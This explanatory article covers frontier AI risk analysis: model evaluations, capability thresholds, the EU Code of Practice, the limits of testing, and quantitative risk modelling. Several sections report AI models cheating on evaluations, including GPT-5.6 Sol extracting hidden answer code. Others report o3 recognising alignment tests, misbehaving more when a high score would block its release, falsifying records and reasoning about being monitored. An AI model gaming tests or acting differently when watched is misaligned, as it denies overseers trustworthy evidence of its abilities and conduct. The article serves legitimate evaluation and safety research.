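# Combining model evaluations with other evidence in frontier AI risk analysis, and judging risk from comparable models

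## Risk, evaluations and the steps of risk analysis

Frontier AI risk analysis estimates how likely the most capable AI models are to contribute to serious harm, and how severe that harm would be. Developers do most of it, usually before they release a model, and outside researchers and regulators check parts of it. The main evidence comes from model evaluations, which test, under set conditions, what a model can do, tends to do or helps people do. Analysts can also use incident records, expert judgement, observations of the model after release, and what they already know about a similar model.

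### Models, systems and what they can do

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose AI (AI that can perform many kinds of task) that matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced AI. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones appear.

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and nearly all current models learned to do this from data. A system combines one or more models with other components to make a usable product, such as a chat interface, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes. Testing the model alone provides no evidence about how well the filter works. If evaluators test only the system, they may conclude that the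 model is harmless when the filter is blocking the harmful requests.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that illustrates the remaining terms. A criminal group with moderate resources attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, write the ransomware and draft convincing phishing messages. Suppose it does this through an office assistant. The model is the neural network that the assistant runs on, and the system is the whole assistant, including its filter and its connection to a mailbox.

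Capability is what the model can do when someone seriously tries to get its best performance, such as whether it can write working ransomware. Propensity is what the model tends to do when it has a choice. This includes whether it complies with the group's request or refuses, and whether it sometimes deceives people to finish a task while doing legitimate office work for an honest user. Affordance is what the model's setting lets it do. If an assistant can only draft text, the criminals have to send each message themselves. Giving the same model a mail account, a place to run code and enough computing power for a thousand parallel copies makes it more dangerous without changing its capability.

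Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks focus on capabilities and propensities, and treat affordances and the context of use less systematically.

### Risk and the five steps

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Ziosi and colleagues take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards. They prefer it to the broader definition in ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and can include good outcomes as well as bad.

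Probability and severity can be combined without multiplying them. Suppose, using invented figures, that one of the firms in the ransomware example compares a 10% chance per year of losing €1 million with a 1% chance per year of losing €10 million. Both average €100,000 a year, but the firm should not treat them as the same risk if it could survive only the smaller loss. Stating probability and severity separately avoids this mistake.

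ISO 31000 also supplies the usual order of work, which Ziosi and colleagues adapt into five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In planning, a developer defines the scope, including the model's intended uses and likely users, and sets the criteria for acceptable risk. Identification means looking for things that could go wrong. Here the developer would record the ransomware pathway, along with its possible causes and consequences and any existing controls. In analysis, the developer works out how likely and how severe the identified harm is. In evaluation, the developer compares that result with the criteria from planning to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer moves to mitigation, taking measures to reduce the risk and then reassessing it, and repeats this until the risk is acceptable.

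Two of these labels come from Ziosi and colleagues rather than ISO 31000. They use "planning" for what the standard calls establishing the scope, context and criteria. They use "mitigation" instead of the standard's "risk treatment" because treatment can include steps that don't reduce harm, such as transferring the risk to someone else.

The fourth label, "risk evaluation", is the most likely to mislead a newcomer. In ISO 31000, it means judging whether a risk is acceptable, whereas a model evaluation is a test whose results feed into the previous step, risk analysis. The literature adds to the confusion. For example, Bengio and colleagues place analysis and evaluation together in a single component of risk management, and list model tests and risk thresholds side by side under it.

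### The main kinds of model evaluation

A question set scores a model's answers to fixed questions, such as how a particular software flaw lets an intruder in. An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and scores how far it gets over many steps. In red-teaming, people or automated systems search for inputs that produce harmful behaviour, adapting as they learn how the model responds. Tests of safeguards measure whether filters and trained refusals withstand attempts to bypass them with prompts (jailbreaks) or further training on additional data (fine-tuning).

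The word "benchmark" applies to more than one of these kinds. It means any standardised test on a fixed set of tasks that allows comparison between models, and it can consist of questions or agent tasks.

The results of a capability test depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out a capability. If testers give a model one attempt at writing ransomware and nowhere to run the code, they learn little about what it could do for a criminal group that gives it fifty attempts and a test machine. Testers also often want a version of the model with few or no safeguards, because refusals hide what the model can do. They measure refusals when they are testing the safeguards themselves.

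### Capability thresholds

Developers need a rule that connects test results to decisions. Most use capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Developers set out these thresholds in safety frameworks, documents that describe how a company plans to manage serious risks from its most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

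Under a safety framework, a developer first names a capability that it would regard as dangerous, such as giving novices meaningful help in making and using a biological weapon. It then chooses evaluations that would reveal that capability. If the results show that the model has reached the threshold, the developer applies the measures it has promised, which might be tighter security around the model, restrictions on access or real-time monitoring of use. Frameworks commonly then require either an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

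Companies' frameworks differ considerably in what they require when a model crosses a threshold, even when the thresholds have the same name. In the 2025 versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI's "High" level called for safeguards and security controls, and its "Critical" level called for halting further development until safeguards and security controls met a specified standard. Meta would not release a model that reached its own "High" level.

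Developers sometimes apply stronger safeguards before they have a clear test result. In 2025, several companies did this as a precaution, announcing that a new model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had passed a threshold. This is a sensible response to an ambiguous test, but it means that heavy safeguards on a model are weak evidence that it has the dangerous capability they guard against.

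The threshold serves as a risk criterion, though it contains no probability. According to Bengio and colleagues, the frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use. A company can therefore decide whether to release a model based on a test score, without anyone having estimated how likely the harm is.

### Testing as one element of five

European rules go further than this, at least on paper. The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the frontier models. Those providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The signatories listed on the Commission's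 page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divides the analysis of each risk into five elements:

1. Model-independent information: facts that do not concern any one model, from sources such as incident databases, forecasts, market analyses and interviews with experts.
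2. Model evaluations.
3. Risk modelling, which sets out the pathway from a model to a harm step by step.
4. Risk estimation, which states the probability and severity of the harm.
5. Post-market monitoring, which gathers information about the model after release, for example through user feedback, incident reports and watching public forums for patterns of use.

Testing is one of the five elements of risk analysis. In the ransomware case, an evaluation might show that the AI model writes working malware. Incident data would indicate how often small firms already suffer such attacks and what they lose. An analyst would connect the two with a risk model, working out which steps of the attack hold criminals back today and how far the AI model removes those obstacles. Only then could the analyst estimate how much harm to expect, and monitoring would later show whether criminals had used the AI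 model that way. The elements also inform each other. Under the Code, for instance, providers use model-independent information, such as incident data, when they design their evaluations.

Samwald and colleagues accept a risk estimate expressed as a single grade such as "moderate", as a position in a matrix of likelihood against impact, or as ranges of probability and of damage in euros.

When providers judge whether a risk is acceptable, however, the Code again focuses on capability. Their risk tiers must refer to model capabilities and may also refer to propensities and risk estimates. Providers must still consider the whole analysis and include a safety margin for error and later change. Samwald and colleagues leave each provider to describe and justify how it weighs a probability estimate against a tier based on a capability score.

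### What remains unsolved

Ziosi and colleagues treat this difficulty as an open research problem. Their 29-author paper, led and published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in February 2026, goes through the five steps of risk management in order. At each step they review the literature, describe current practice and list the unresolved problems. They classify each problem as a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, or a failure to carry out what people already agree on, and they name who should work on it. They propose no solutions and do not claim that the list is complete.

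One entry concerns how developers can systematically combine evidence from evaluations, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies (experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model) into a coherent risk model. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a poor fit with established risk management, so on their account developers cannot simply borrow a finished method from an older industry.

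The paper, the Code and the *International AI Safety Report* have contributors in common, which accounts for some of their agreement on terms and priorities. Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired another, also chairs the *Report*. The observation that nobody has a settled way to combine the evidence is more persuasive because it comes partly from people who helped write rules that depend on such a method.

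Anyone judging the risk of a frontier model must decide what other evidence to combine with the results of model evaluations, and how much weight to give each piece. They must also decide when evidence about one model can support conclusions about another. This second question arises largely because evaluations take time. Samwald and colleagues regard at least 20 business days as appropriate for most kinds of evaluation and most risks, so a developer that releases several closely related models has good reason to reuse earlier evidence. The Code allows a reduced assessment for a model that is sufficiently similar to one whose risk the provider has already accepted, so safety depends partly on how "sufficiently similar" is defined.

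## Why an evaluation result is not a risk estimate

An evaluation might find that the ransomware model wrote working ransomware in 10% of attempts. An analyst needs three inferences to estimate risk from that result. The first is that the 10% reflects what the model can really do. The second is that this capability makes a difference to criminals who work outside a laboratory, against firms that defend themselves. The third converts that difference into a number of attacks per year and an amount of damage. Any of these inferences can fail while the other two hold, and better testing helps mainly with the first.

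### From score to capability

Under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out a model's best performance, is the plainest way for a score to mislead. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Project Naptime then put new scaffolding (the software that feeds a model instructions, tools and results) around the same model, which then exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

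A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A failure shows that one team, with one set-up, did not get the model to succeed, and a later team with better scaffolding might. Barnett and Thiergart say that testers have no principled way to tell how close they have come to the model's best performance. A model may also learn a missing skill from material in its prompt, so someone who supplies the right documents could get further than the testers did.

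Faults in a test can push a score either way. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the surrounding code, and must write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, described its audit of it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details missing from the description, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

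These rates do not apply to all 500 problems, because the auditors chose ones that o3 struggled with. Even so, 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore score only about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

However, some models had been trained on the answers. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem statement, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of these problems, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

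OpenAI advised other developers to use the benchmark SWE-bench Pro and later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit that found about 30% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken. Over eight months, frontier models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed all the sound tasks and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least ten points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes are probably undeserved, because the auditors found that some tests were lenient enough to accept an incomplete fix. OpenAI uses such results in decisions under its safety framework, so the errors also affect its risk analysis.

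Cheating by the model raises a different problem, because testers must decide how to count it. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with such attempts:

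| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

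A model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that o3 sometimes remarked in its reasoning that a scenario looked like a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). This recognition had a causal effect on how often the model misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined o3's training to find where the habit came from. During a stage of training aimed only at capabilities, the share of alignment tests that the model explicitly identified as such rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it was not trained on any alignment tests in that stage.

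Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish evaluation transcripts from ordinary ones, drawn from a set of 746. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest in that family. Because the models were prompted to make this judgment, the experiment doesn't show how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer.

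The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that looked for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily models comply depending on whether they think they are being observed. Only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1%. Another study it cites found that stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model to suppress signs of test awareness. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. The effect probably depends heavily on the model and the scenario.

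Capability tests seem less exposed to this problem than propensity tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3 never said it was in an alignment test while taking capability tests. But they also describe a scenario in which the model learns that a high score will block its release. In that scenario, the share of runs with misaligned actions rose from 1.7% after the capabilities stage to 10.8% in the released version. A developer that announces stricter treatment for models above a capability threshold creates a milder form of the same incentive.

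Testers cannot rule out that a model recognizes an evaluation just because its output never says so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models with public weights. In each model, internal activity at some layer distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary conversation better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of the model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. Part of that internal signal may only reflect the difference between exam questions and casual chat. Still, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that what a model learned about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely in them, even when it doesn't say it recognizes them. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of at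 least one frontier model, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### From capability to effect in the world

Even if testers measure a capability correctly, the result may not hold outside the test. This is the problem of external validity. A test fixes the goal, the surroundings, the user and usually the number of AI systems involved, all of which vary in real use.

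Goals in a test have to be precise enough to score, whereas a criminal group might start with only a wish to extort money from small firms and work out the details as it went along. This difference matters even for ordinary programming work. OpenAI observes that the bug reports behind SWE-bench Pro come from projects where people settled the details in long exchanges. A model that gets only the written report may fail where a programmer would have asked a question. A model might equally do well on a precise task and badly on a vague one, so it is hard to predict whether a test will overstate or understate its ability.

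Real surroundings also contain distractions and change over time. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) added harmless services to a network that contained a flaw. Some models that could exploit the flaw in isolation then failed to, largely because they got stuck investigating the wrong machines. In the same report, two models with similar scores on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity performed very differently in simulated attacks. Qwen-2.5-72b scored 88.9% on one of the question sets, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, scored 90.2%. On the simulated attacks, Qwen scored 0 and Claude scored 41.7 out of 100.

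Some failures appear only in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that relies on outdated information, which a test with fixed, current documents would miss. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing a test's format can shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. It concludes that testing a bare model does not accurately describe a model that people will use as an agent, with tools and many steps.

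The people using a model can increase or reduce the effect of its capabilities. An expert can notice a model's mistake and correct it, so together they may achieve more than the model did in testing. A novice may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or to carry out good advice. Answers to written questions cannot distinguish these cases, so evaluators need an experiment with human participants, such as a randomised trial in a biology laboratory. The setting also limits what people can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that completing a task in a test reveals little about when a system will attempt it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment permits the harm.

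Researchers know least about the risks from several AI systems acting together. The Shanghai AI Lab tested whether groups of agents would cooperate in fraud, but it gave no risk rating for collusion. It argued that this risk can't be assessed solely from the relationship between a single model's capability and risk. Bengio and colleagues mention collusion and correlated failures among agents as concerns, but describe the empirical evidence as limited.

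### From effect to probability and severity

Even if we knew everything a model enables criminals to do, we would not know how often they would do it. The table below compares two deployments of one model, which wrote working ransomware in 10% of test attempts. The first is an assistant for one company's staff, who log in under their own names. The second is a free service that anyone can join. All the figures, including the 10%, are invented.

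| Invented figures | Company assistant | Public service |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts per year | 40 | 4,000 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 5% | 20% |
| Share of those that produce working ransomware (the test score) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of working ransomware that leads to a successful attack | 5% | 5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.01 | 4 |
| Average loss per attack | €200,000 | €200,000 |
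| Expected loss per year | €2,000 | €800,000 |

The expected loss is 400 times higher in the public service, even though the model and the score are the same. Doubling the score to 20% would double the loss in both columns. Raising the public service's safeguards to the company's level would cut its loss by three quarters. In this example, a developer that studied only the score would miss larger influences on the loss.

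The chance of at least one successful attack depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* attempts. For the company assistant, *p* is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.00025, and 40 attempts give a chance of about 1% per year. For the public service, *p* is 0.001, and 4,000 attempts give a chance of about 98%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, and we cannot tell how doubtful from a score alone. A model may score 10% because it solves each task on one attempt in ten, in which case a user who keeps trying will eventually succeed on any task. Another model may get the same score because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, so retrying doesn't help. The assumption is also doubtful for safeguards, because a criminal who finds a way past a filter can reuse it and share it with others.

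An analyst would have to estimate severity separately, taking the loss of €200,000 from records of past attacks. An average loss also doesn't show how severe a rare attack can be, such as one that shuts down a hospital. The table counts every attack that involves the model, including those that the criminals would have carried out without it. An analyst would have to subtract those attacks to find the model's marginal risk (the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline).

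### What the Shanghai AI Lab could not conclude

These gaps limited what the Shanghai AI Lab could conclude in July 2025, when it evaluated 18 models for seven kinds of risk. It sorted the results into three zones: green for routine deployment with monitoring, yellow for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red for suspending development or deployment. No model reached red, but for biological and chemical risks the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in yellow. They said that any stronger claim would require further in-depth assessment and detailed threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm and how.

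The models scored high in biology. On a test of finding a deliberate error in a laboratory procedure, OpenAI's o4-mini got 45.1% right, against 38.4% for human experts. On WMDP-Biology, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, all 18 models beat the expert baseline of 60.5%, though that baseline came from only two experts. The 18 included models small enough to run on a single good computer. All the models also beat the experts on the equivalent chemistry questions.

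The researchers could not infer a risk level from these scores, and they state most of the reasons themselves. They regarded experiments with human participants as the most direct way to measure this risk and used automated benchmarks as a substitute. A test that every model passes cannot distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Finding an error in a written procedure is also different from carrying out the procedure by hand. They left out some capabilities that might matter a great deal, such as using specialised biological software, because no standard benchmark existed.

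The results on refusals were just as hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 refused 54.9% of openly dangerous biological questions but only 12.8% of those designed to resemble more sophisticated misuse. An analyst couldn't choose between those rates without knowing how real offenders phrase their requests.

The same researchers were bolder and less consistent about cyberattacks. They wrote that the risk had a "clear upper bound" because the models failed at tasks beyond a certain difficulty. That did not fit one of their own results, in which a mid-sized Qwen model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team 132 minutes. In the next paragraph, they said they could not rule out that frontier models had crossed the yellow line. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity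 competition that year. This suggests that a ceiling measured with one set of models and tools is weak evidence of what other AI systems can do, though it does not refute the finding about the 18 models tested.

Version 1.5 of the report, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), keeps biological and chemical risk in its overall table but reports no new experiments on them. The biological question therefore remains unsettled, and the July 2025 position is the latest in these versions. The update covers five other areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It also extends the simulated attacks to 32 environments and tests ways of reducing the risks.

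### When a failed test can rule a risk out

Defenders of evaluations can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that an analyst may not need to estimate a risk if a test can exclude it. Suppose a model cannot write a short program that opens a file, changes its contents and saves it. Ransomware has to do this thousands of times, so the model cannot write ransomware on its own. The analyst can reach that conclusion without counting criminals or calculating losses.

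If a harm requires a capability, and any model with that capability would pass a test, then a model that fails the test cannot cause the harm. This argument is weaker the more often a capable model would fail anyway. In another invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and knows that a model without it always fails the test. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to about 1%. If poor elicitation means that a capable model would fail half the time, a failure lowers it only to 11%.

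The first of these cases applies only if several conditions hold. Every plausible route to the harm must require the task, and there must be no person or other software that can do it instead. In the ransomware example, a criminal with basic programming skills could write the missing part, so the test would rule out only the risk from people who cannot program. The task must also be much easier than the harmful act, so that a model that fails the task would not become capable of the act through small improvements in scaffolding. The test items must be sound, which testers can check by confirming that competent people pass them. Finally, the model must really attempt the task, without refusing or deliberately underperforming.

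Finally, testers must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as anyone who will later use it. This condition, which Barnett and Thiergart apply to misuse, is hard to meet. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it on dangerous tasks. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or if someone steals them. Even if the weights stay secure, testers are more likely to outdo an amateur than a state intelligence service.

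METR used a form of this argument for an earlier OpenAI model. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* gives the model a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even at the top of that range, the model would fail half the time at tasks that take a person just under six hours, so it is unlikely to be able to run a research programme alone. METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to two threats, the automation of AI research and a model that copies itself and operates out of control. It based this judgement on the time horizon and also on finding no change in the model's affordances, architecture or training incentives that mattered for risk.

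The argument was much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even when METR counted all cheating as failure, the upper end of the interval was 40 hours. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This time it based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR judged the risk to be low in both cases, but the later judgement relied much less on the failed tests.

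Failing an evaluation becomes weaker evidence of low risk as models become more capable. Strong models pass the easy tasks and fail only hard ones, but a model that fails a hard task may still be able to cause harm by an easier route. Long tasks are expensive to build, so there are fewer of them, and a handful of doubtful results can change the estimate substantially. Models also become better at recognising tests and exploiting faults in them. Attackers change their behaviour too. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a well-resourced group has little reason to spend months eliciting a capability from a model that is worse than its own staff, but good reason to do so once the model offers something new.

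### Barnett and Thiergart's limits and the later evidence

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. In principle, evaluations can also assess the risk that people will misuse an existing model, if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. But they cannot reliably forecast the specific capabilities of future models, robustly assess the risk from a model that pursues its own ends, or cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Barnett and Thiergart hold that more thorough testing of the present kind, which infers capabilities from behaviour, will not remove these limits.

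Passing a task sets a lower bound on a model's capability only after someone has checked how the model passed. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that their claim that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the capability is too strong. GPT-5.2 passed problems partly because it remembered the software's history, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a time horizon above 270 hours if METR had accepted every success at face value.

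Barnett and Thiergart's claim about upper bounds fits the strongest models better than weaker ones. METR's judgement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a reasonable upper bound for practical purposes, because the model fell so far short of what the threat required. Nobody can prove how large that gap is, as Barnett and Thiergart could object, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a sufficiently small probability and doesn't require proof from any other evidence. The objection is much stronger when the gap is only about as large as the measurement error, as it was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

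Barnett and Thiergart's scepticism about forecasting has held up only in part. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend for the length of software tasks it could complete, so a broad measure of capability was somewhat predictable, at least for that release. But Barnett and Thiergart are mainly concerned with whether developers can rely on precursors, milder capabilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones and give warning of them. A smooth trend in task length does not show that a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill late enough, or gradually enough, for anyone to notice.

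Their claim about models that pursue their own ends has the most support. For example, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that in a scenario that tempts o3 to falsify records, its misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of capabilities training and release. Its reasoning about how it might be graded or monitored fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may now behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing such reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which.

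METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies if the model had them. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of bad behaviour in tests would then not be clear evidence that a model is safer. METR says that the usual testing before release cannot resolve this uncertainty, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

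## Risk modelling and expert elicitation

A test score leaves out most of the figures that a risk estimate needs, such as the number of attempted attacks. Risk modelling is a way to organise those figures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly than the Code of Practice does, to cover both the pathway to a harm and the estimate of its likelihood and severity.

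The approach comes from engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the study as the first large-scale use of these techniques on a complex system. They explain that AI is harder to model because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system used in open-ended settings.

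### From a scenario to an estimate

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the most detailed attempt so far to apply risk modelling to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

The analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Standard lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 combinations, far too many to study. For the cyber study, the analysts kept nine, preferring attacks that have been common, that are realistic for the attacker and that AI could plausibly make easier. In one of them, a criminal group breaks into a small firm through a flaw in its public-facing software, then demands money both to unlock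 the firm's files and to keep them private.

They then break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. The cyber study took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. The study left out any tactic that an attacker could fail at and still succeed overall.

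The analysts next estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI, from crime statistics, past cases and expert review. To check whether reviewers were examining the figures, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. This shows that he would notice a badly wrong number, but not that the other nine were right.

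The fourth step links parts of the scenario to benchmarks. The cyber study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. Analysts can rank the tasks in both from easy to hard, and no model was close to solving either benchmark when the study began.

Experts then estimate how AI changes each part of the scenario. They assume that a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group using that model is to write the malware it needs. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve from benchmark performance to probability. Analysts can later use the curve to estimate the probability for a new AI model without assembling the experts again, but any flaw in the benchmark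 score will also affect the risk estimate.

Finally, the analysts combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose that criminal groups make 20 ransomware attempts a year against the firms in one small region, and that a group must complete four steps to succeed. The figures are invented.

| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI |
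|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 30 |
| Getting into the firm's network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Taking over an administrator's account | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Writing ransomware that the firm's defences miss | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Getting the firm to pay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Expected successes per year | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Without AI, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.03, so 20 attempts a year would give 0.6 expected successes. AI doubles the chance of writing effective ransomware and raises the number of attempts by half, so expected successes triple to 1.8. The marginal risk is therefore 1.2 successful attacks per year.

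But the 0.6 for writing ransomware is a guess. Suppose the analyst thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, where 0.3 would mean that AI doesn't help with this step. The other figures in the column multiply to 3, so expected successes range from 0.9 to 2.7. The analyst can still conclude that AI increases the risk, because even 0.9 exceeds the baseline of 0.6. But the risk could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 times the baseline, and at the low end the increase comes entirely from the extra attempts.

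The average stays at 1.8 if the range is symmetrical, but changes if the range is lopsided. For example, the best guess for attempts might still be 30, but with a possible range of 20 to 100. SaferAI's method describes such quantities with a PERT distribution, a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. The average is then 40 attempts, which raises expected successes to 2.4 even though no best guess has changed. Multiplying best guesses can therefore understate a risk.

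With both inputs uncertain, the lowest possible result is 0.6 and the highest is 9, but neither is likely, because both inputs would have to be extreme at once. To estimate how likely different results are, the simulation draws a value for each input, such as 50 attempts and 0.45 for writing ransomware, and calculates the result, which here is 2.25. It repeats this thousands of times. If both inputs follow PERT distributions, about nine results in ten fall between 1.2 and 4.2.

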